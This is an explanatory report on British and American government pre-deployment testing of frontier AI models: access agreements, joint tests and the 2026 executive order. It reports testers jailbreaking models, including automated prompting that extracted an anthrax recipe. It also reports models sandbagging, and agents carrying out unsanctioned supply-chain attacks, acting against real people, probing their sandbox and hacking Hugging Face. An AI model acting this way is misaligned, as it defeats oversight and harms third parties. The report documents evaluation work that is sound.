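# Which Government Tests a Frontier AI Model First: National Pre-Deployment Testing and the Disputes over Access

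## Which governments test frontier AI models before release

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company that developed an AI model tests it before the company releases it to customers or the public. The governments that have done most of this testing are the United Kingdom, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States, through CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. Both concentrate on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 were frontier models in September 2026, but a model can lose that status within months.

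Nearly all of this testing is voluntary for developers. Their agreement matters most for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone, including government testers, can then download and run it.

### What the testers look for

Ministers set AISI's remit. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech would stay with other parts of his department. He added that some risks might come from the models themselves, without any malicious user. The American list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super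 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that carries CAISI's newest name, is close to the British one. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds hidden backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.)

In cyber tests, evaluators place the model in a simulated computer network and record how much of an attack it can complete. One of AISI's simulations has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026, was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to AISI's *Blog*.

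Questions about weapons usually trigger the model's safeguards, which are its trained refusals and the filters around it. Reporters from The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

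Testing a model with its safeguards on measures the strength of those safeguards, but it is a poor measure of the model's underlying capability, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have given a useful answer. Testers who want to measure that capability therefore ask for safeguards-off access, meaning a version of the model without its refusals or filters. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers must still prompt, equip and tune the model so that the test shows what it can do, a process called elicitation that takes time and computing power. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limit on how much computing power an AI agent could use changed the capability that its tests measured.

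Loss of control is harder to define, but it covers models that act outside their instructions or escape human oversight. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, described a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and experiments to detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened the security of its testing environment.

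### Testing before release and after it

A tester who finds a weakness before release can report it to the developer before users can exploit it. Beaumont counted dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI had found in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's refusals across many kinds of request. After release, any user can exploit a weakness until the developer fixes it. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix it completely, because other people already hold copies.

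Early testing also gives network defenders advance warning. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the White House hurriedly set up a task force when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 arrived in spring 2026 with much stronger cyber skills, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the federal agency that helps defend critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget for CAISI, but the sequence of events is a fair illustration of how learning about new capabilities late hampers a government.

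Testing after release lets the tester see the finished product with its filters in place and examine models whose developers never offered access. CAISI's agreements cover testing both before and after release, but the boundary between the two can be unclear. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not make it public. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days after the announcement. Whether AISI tested the model before release depends on whether a restricted launch counts as a release.

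### The testing bodies

AISI originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at a summit at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security", to stress risks with security implications. The institute's staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and by the end of 2025 they had tested more than 30 models. AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. According to The New York Times, its researchers also do not learn how developers train their best models.

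The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In a statement published by his department, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. CAISI continued testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet been released.

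The centre presumably took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A staff page that NIST (2026) updated on 30 September uses the new name, but NIST's news items from the summer still use CAISI.

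The New York Times puts £360 million of British government money beside about $10 million for CAISI, but the American figure is for a single year and the British one appears to be a total over several. A Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, gives AISI's yearly budget as about £66 million but cites no source. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

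The $10 million figure for CAISI is also incomplete. IFP adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and estimates about $15 million for 2026. On these numbers, AISI has roughly six times as much money as CAISI. The gap may narrow, because NIST asked Congress in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* to raise CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million and to fund 34 more posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. *NIST Budget Update*, a June slide presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gave the target as $28 million. Congress had not yet decided at that point. The new scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, while AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). At the end of September, CAISI's frontier assessment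 team was not hiring.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Latest budget | About £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr | About $15 million in 2026 including a loan, according to IFP |
| Staff | About 100, according to The New York Times | Some part of the 93 AI posts that NIST has in all |
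| Legal powers over developers | None | None of its own; works by voluntary agreement |
| Publishes results | In part; much of its research goes only to certain agencies and companies | In part; at its present budget it aims for four reports on frontier models in 2027 |

A second American agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), has become involved more recently. The NSA handles signals intelligence within the Defense Department and has a Super Intelligence Security Center. On 16 October 2026, that centre, CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly published guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents escape control during training or testing. The agencies want companies to report such incidents voluntarily to CAISI and the NSA (National Law Review, 2026). The NSA's involvement makes sense because CAISI's official duty is to lead unclassified evaluations, while Executive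 Order 14409 has the government use a classified benchmark of cyber capability to single out certain models.

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission set up the office in 2024. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed their own institutes. Several countries compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI has also signed a research agreement with its Australian counterpart.

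### American models and a British tester

The leading closed models come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) The nearest rivals from other countries are Chinese open-weight models, which are less capable. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So a tester who wants to see a new level of capability when it first appears will usually need an American company's consent.

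Britain has the best-funded government tester, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard. Its specialist institute, AISI, is larger than the US centre, CAISI, but the companies whose models Britain most wants to test are under US jurisdiction, not British. IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it, almost as much as AISI seems to receive now. IFP calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its total budget on testing as Britain does.

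These comparisons leave out much of the American government's capacity. Experts from across the government can join CAISI's evaluations, and CAISI works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, whose spending on AI testing does not appear in CAISI's budget. The American government can therefore be well informed even if CAISI is small, though AISI's specialist team, with its long record of published tests, is harder to replace.

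For a time, each side could supply what the other lacked. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. By the end of that year they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The arrangement always depended on the companies being willing to give a foreign government access to their models, and on the US government allowing it.

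In September 2026 that second condition came into doubt. According to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior American official defended the policy, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. AISI's lack of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 has firmer support, because its director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Reports that the White House had withdrawn the request followed in October. The dispute leaves open who gets a new model first, what authority one government has to put itself ahead of another, and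 how much the tests suffer when a tester gets the model late or never.

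## How a model reaches government testers, and in what order

The developer of a closed model controls most of the steps between training and a government test. It decides whether to sign an agreement with the tester, which version to hand over, how much access to allow and when to release the model to the public. The tester chooses the tests and writes up the findings. Because the testing is voluntary, much of the process depends on what developers have agreed to in writing.

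### The agreements

Companies made the first promises at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. A minister told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. This left them considerable discretion, because it did not settle who would judge what was "appropriate". Britain also welcomed commitments to let AISI test frontier models before deployment. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts seven laboratories that had committed to this.

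By spring 2024 there were complaints that little had come of the promises made at Bletchley. Computing (2024), a British technology magazine, wrote in May that AISI was not testing large language models and mentioned rumblings in the technology press. But AISI had reported in February that pre-deployment testing was under way, and in its *Fourth progress report*, published in May, it wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. AISI therefore had some early access, though a complaint that access had been slow to arrive would have been fair. One model was not much after the promises at Bletchley, and the results that AISI published in May came from models that were already public.

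Access then improved. In June 2024 AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. By November, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with AISI on tests of their most advanced models.

CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set out a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. From the start,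 the US institute also planned to work "in close collaboration" with Britain's AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST said the purposes of the new agreements included voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". It did not mention the British institute this time. A press release is weak evidence of an agreement's terms, but the omission is consistent with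 the administration's move from shared safety research towards national security.

AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025. On 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI's announcement, it added a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can become more resilient. AISI mentions no right to receive a model before release in its brief descriptions of the two agreements. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations".

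### From the choice of a version to the release

Once an agreement exists, the developer chooses which version of the model the tester will see. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so an early test usually examines an unfinished one. In 2025 AISI examined what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. A year earlier, OpenAI had given British and American testers an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) therefore describes the government tests as tests of "a version" of the model. Testers can ask for the final version, or to test again if the developer later changes the model, but they cannot insist on either.

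The developer also decides how much of the model the tester can reach. With the most limited access, the tester sends prompts through an interface and gets answers, much as a paying customer would. Deeper access includes a version of the model with its safeguards off. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI models with limited or absent guardrails. That is a stronger claim than NIST's own, which is that developers "frequently" provide such models, not that they are obliged to.

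Outsiders often have to guess what access a tester had. The forum post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred that AISI had probably received only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic's model card described techniques for getting answers without refusals as "internal". This inference relies on what Anthropic left out, and it may be wrong.

A tester may also want to read the model's chain of thought, a passage many models write to work through a problem before they answer or act. AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and the chain of thought is an obvious place to look for signs of this. If the developer hides it or supplies only a summary, the tester has to judge from the answers and actions alone.

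The deepest access is to the model's weights. A tester who has them can run the model on government computers, study its internal activity and retrain it to remove refusals. With a closed model, only the developer can provide them. Even this access does not include the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued in *Safety first?* that it is very hard to assess whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities without knowing what is in that data.

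All these forms of access come with security conditions. The developer wants assurance that nobody will steal an unreleased model or leak what it can do, while the tester has to keep a capable model away from real systems. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, but test environments can leak information. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI later had a more serious incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A developer that loses confidence in a tester's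 security can withhold its next model, and the tester cannot overrule it.

The tester decides how to run the tests. In 2024 AISI and CAISI followed the same routine for both models they tested together. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then corrected the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results. A tester can repeat this process only while it has access to the model, and under a voluntary agreement it cannot force the developer to extend that access. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current evaluation practices suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators.

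The tester then reports its findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then "report something back to us". Companies do this voluntarily. AISI can tell other parts of the British government about a weakness, or publish it, but it cannot order a company to fix it.

The developer then decides whether and when to release the model. In both of their 2024 joint reports, AISI and CAISI warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model was safe or appropriate for release. Their tests were not a form of licensing, so a developer could release a model with a weakness it knew about, or before a tester had finished.

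### Four orders of testing

When two governments want to test the same model, there are four possible orders:

- In joint testing, two bodies test the model together and share methods and results.
- In parallel testing, they test it at the same time but separately.
- In sequential testing, one body tests first and the next receives the model only afterwards.
- In post-release testing, a body starts after the developer has released the model.

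Joint and parallel testing let both governments warn the developer before release, though the developer has to support two teams at once. Sequential testing is easier on the developer and limits how many people handle an unreleased model, but the second government has to wait however long the first one takes. If the developer releases the model before the second government's turn, that government can test it only after release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for sequential testing, with the United States first.

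The country that tests first has varied. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results in June 2024, two months before the American institute announced its agreement with Anthropic. Sometimes only one country tests a model. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, CAISI evaluated it alone and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of release, though still behind the leading American ones, according to NIST.

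### What Britain and the United States promised each other

The two governments could have settled the order on 1 April 2024, when Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Donelan described the memorandum to MPs two weeks later in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). AISI announced it as a "landmark" agreement under which the institutes would jointly test advanced models and "share model access".

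The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is more cautious. According to it, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, collaborate on technical research and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test, but on a "publicly accessible model", meaning one its developer has already released. The summary has no clause on sharing access to models and sets no order of testing. It describes only "key elements" of the memorandum, so the full text may go further. But the public evidence for a promise to share access is AISI's one-line description, and there is none that either country agreed to wait for the other.

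The institutes also intended to share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts matter because the developers own the models. If a company's agreement with one institute forbids that institute to pass on what it learns, the partnership does not override the agreement. The two governments also could not share access that no company had given them.

### The joint tests of 2024

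In practice, the institutes soon went beyond a test of a public model by testing two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each developer initial findings before its model's release and published their reports on 19 November and 18 December. The reports use CAISI's old name, US AISI.

Both institutes called this joint testing. Their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explains that each ran its own tests while they collaborated on methods and on interpreting the findings. The news service MLex called the tests "parallel" in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and quoted the institutes' own phrase "separate but complementary tests". Both descriptions are partly right, because the staff conferred but each published score came from one institute.

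The Claude tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. CAISI relied mainly on public collections of tasks, including 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them its own private ones, and private tests of software engineering and general reasoning. For the o1 tests, experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped CAISI with cyber, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

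The main scores below come from two summaries by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared each new model with several already public ones, and the table gives the best score among the public models.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
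|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber challenges | AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% (46% in the technical report) | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human improvement) | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

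The new Claude model did better than the best comparison model on the British cyber tests and slightly worse on the American ones. The American scores were 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges, a difference of one challenge. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 tasks with scores like these, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, far more than the gap, so the American result doesn't clearly conflict with the British one.

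The American tests showed a bigger lead for o1. The model solved every challenge that any of the comparison models had solved, and three more in cryptography that none of them had. AISI found no such lead. Its published figures for apprentice-level tasks differ. o1 solved 36% of them according to the summary, but 46%, level with the best comparison model, according to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI 2024). Neither figure puts o1 ahead of the older models. On easier tasks, which AISI rated as suitable for a "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model 90%.

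CAISI published its biology findings on both models but AISI withheld its own, so readers cannot check whether the two institutes agreed in the field where a mistake could be most dangerous. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions about laboratory research when it had no extra tools. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts and the other models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also raised o1's scores.

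CAISI and AISI did agree in their findings on Claude's safeguards. CAISI got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and AISI, which also used private ones, found that testers could "routinely" circumvent them. The institutes reported no tests of o1's safeguards, perhaps because the version they had was missing some of them.

The institutes described their access in both cases only as a "limited period", with no number of days. They said the limited time meant that users would probably discover better ways of working with the models and, in Claude's case, more thorough ways around its safeguards. Faults remained after the first full run of the o1 tests, so staff fixed what they could and ran everything again.

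The testers gave other reasons for caution. They spent far less on the models' attempts than paying a person for the same work would cost, and a user who spent more might get better performance from the models. In the Claude exercise, they tuned their software particularly to the two Claude models, which could have disadvantaged the OpenAI models. They also warned that tests on an updated version of either model might give different results.

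### Kimi K3

The two bodies worked together again in July 2026, on Kimi K3, another model from Moonshot AI. The company released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release but before the planned date for the weights. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

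In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June, averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best American models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it access to the network. They noted that the simulation was easier to attack than a real network because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

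The second test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never exploited a flaw fully enough to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American closed models, so those scores are for a setup that ordinary users do not get.

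The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on the browser test alone. AISI planned to test the model again once its weights were public, on the same basis as other open-weight models.

Unlike in 2024, the institutes published a single set of results under both names, so this testing was more fully joint than the earlier exercises. The two governments were still cooperating closely two months before the reported White House request, but the model they tested was Chinese and already released, so neither needed an American company's permission or had to wait its turn for access.

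## The American framework for first access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies to design a procedure that would let developers show certain models to the US government early. An executive order binds agencies, but it can create new duties for companies only where Congress has already granted that power.

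In May, some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group. The draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access. Industry representatives argued that such a long review would slow product releases, and the order Trump signed asks for up to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

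### What the order sets up

The procedure begins with a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models, which the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) must develop. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director, who heads ONCD, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others from the Defense Department.

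Cyber capability is the order's only criterion for covering a model. As written, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. AISI and CAISI test for both cyber and biological risks, so the order overlaps with only part of their work.

The threshold is classified, but developers can ask the government about a model still under development. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a developer may learn little more than the result. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to answer and that developers have limited ability to challenge the answer.

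The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The next stage is release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, this early release is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In another section, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

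Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore gives officials no power to demand a model or delay its release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* likewise advises clients that developers who take part keep control over the public release date.

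### When the 30 days end

The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and that clause doesn't mention the public. Many summaries instead count the 30 days back from a model's public release, including EDUCAUSE's and Forlini's (2026) report for Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

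Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and utilities and two months before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government would get it on 2 October, a day after the banks and utilities.

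Several lawyers have read the clause correctly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect government access to be followed by a narrower release to trusted partners rather than an immediate public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical legal analysis, says press accounts of a 30-day wait before public release are mistaken, unless they use "public" in an unusual sense.

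The order envisages up to 30 days for the government's period of access but sets no limit on the partners' period. Just Security argues that a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. The government might also keep its own access after the 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody has defined when the review period starts, on what grounds officials could extend it or what happens when it ends. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power.

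### Whether AISI has to wait its turn

The order does not mention foreign governments or their testing institutes. Whether AISI has to wait for a covered model depends largely on the meaning of "trusted partner", which the order does not define. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted the missing definition in its summary.

If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the procedure would give the model to the US government first and to AISI up to 30 days later. American officials would also have a say in whether AISI became a partner. The phrase "other trusted partners" offers some support for counting AISI as one. It seems to treat the US government as a trusted partner, so the category could include public bodies as well as companies.

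The rest of the order suggests that AISI is not a trusted partner. It connects trusted partners with protecting critical infrastructure, and AISI doesn't run any. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, gives critical infrastructure companies as its example of trusted partners. The order also describes partners as receiving a "release", whereas AISI's tests take place before a developer releases a model. If these distinctions hold, AISI falls outside the procedure, and a developer could give AISI a covered model on the same day it gives the model to the US government, or earlier, without departing from the order.

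*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, takes a harsher view, describing the order as a precedent for American access ahead of any other organisation or country. This may well be how the scheme works in practice, but the order's text puts the government ahead only of "other trusted partners". The literal reading, in which AISI need not wait, seems stronger.

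The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order could still contain a stricter rule. When they finished it in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not reply. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so its access to recent models doesn't settle the question either.

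### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on 4 August that the three companies had not seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen only the draft.

On 4 August officials briefed a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and told them that the White House would not publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that those present could not scan or photograph the final text, so they have had to rely largely on memory. Public knowledge of the contents therefore comes mostly from unnamed people's recollections.

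The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Unlike the order's definition, this one requires the model to be closed, and its "national security risks" could extend beyond hacking to threats such as biological weapons. Perhaps officials use the classified benchmark to fill in the details, but outsiders can't tell.

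The sources also said that the model stays in a high-security environment for up to 30 days before release, where few employees can use it and detailed logs record who does. Officials from across the administration take part in the review. At the briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form. Testers would then not have to judge an unfinished model, as they had to with o1 in 2024. But the government would also be testing shortly before release, when a delay is most inconvenient for the developer and for any tester waiting for the government to finish.

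The order's confidentiality terms apply to the access the government receives, so they seem to bind officials, not the developer. If the framework also restricts whom the developer may admit during those 30 days, a foreign tester such as AISI could lose its turn to test, even if no rule mentions foreign governments. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the framework includes such a restriction.

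The order makes no distinction between open and closed models, so leaving out open-weight models was the officials' choice. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models. The exclusion makes sense for Chinese companies, which have little reason to seek Washington's favour, but less sense for an American company about to publish the weights of a model with strong cyber skills, when early review would be especially useful.

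#### The reasons for secrecy

The administration has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark and, according to Axios, the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an unnamed White House official replied that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

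There are plausible security reasons for secrecy. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know where the government keeps unreleased models. But officials could withhold those details and publish the rest. De Mooy points out that American export controls have worked this way for decades: the government publishes thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies know their obligations, and keeps its assessment methods classified.

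Semafor reported industry concerns that firms not at the briefing might decline to take part because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Axios found that companies wanted to know early whether a model under development was likely to qualify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to Axios' sources, the final text also lacked any process for companies to publicly report incidents involving unreleased models. This gap looked worse after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

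The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October 2026.

### Who does what in Washington

The order divides the work among agencies including the NSA, which works mostly in secret, and NIST, which publishes standards for industry. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers expect the reviews to operate as a classified intelligence function because the NSA, rather than a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department, makes the decision on each model.

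| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered; it helps to develop the benchmark and the framework |
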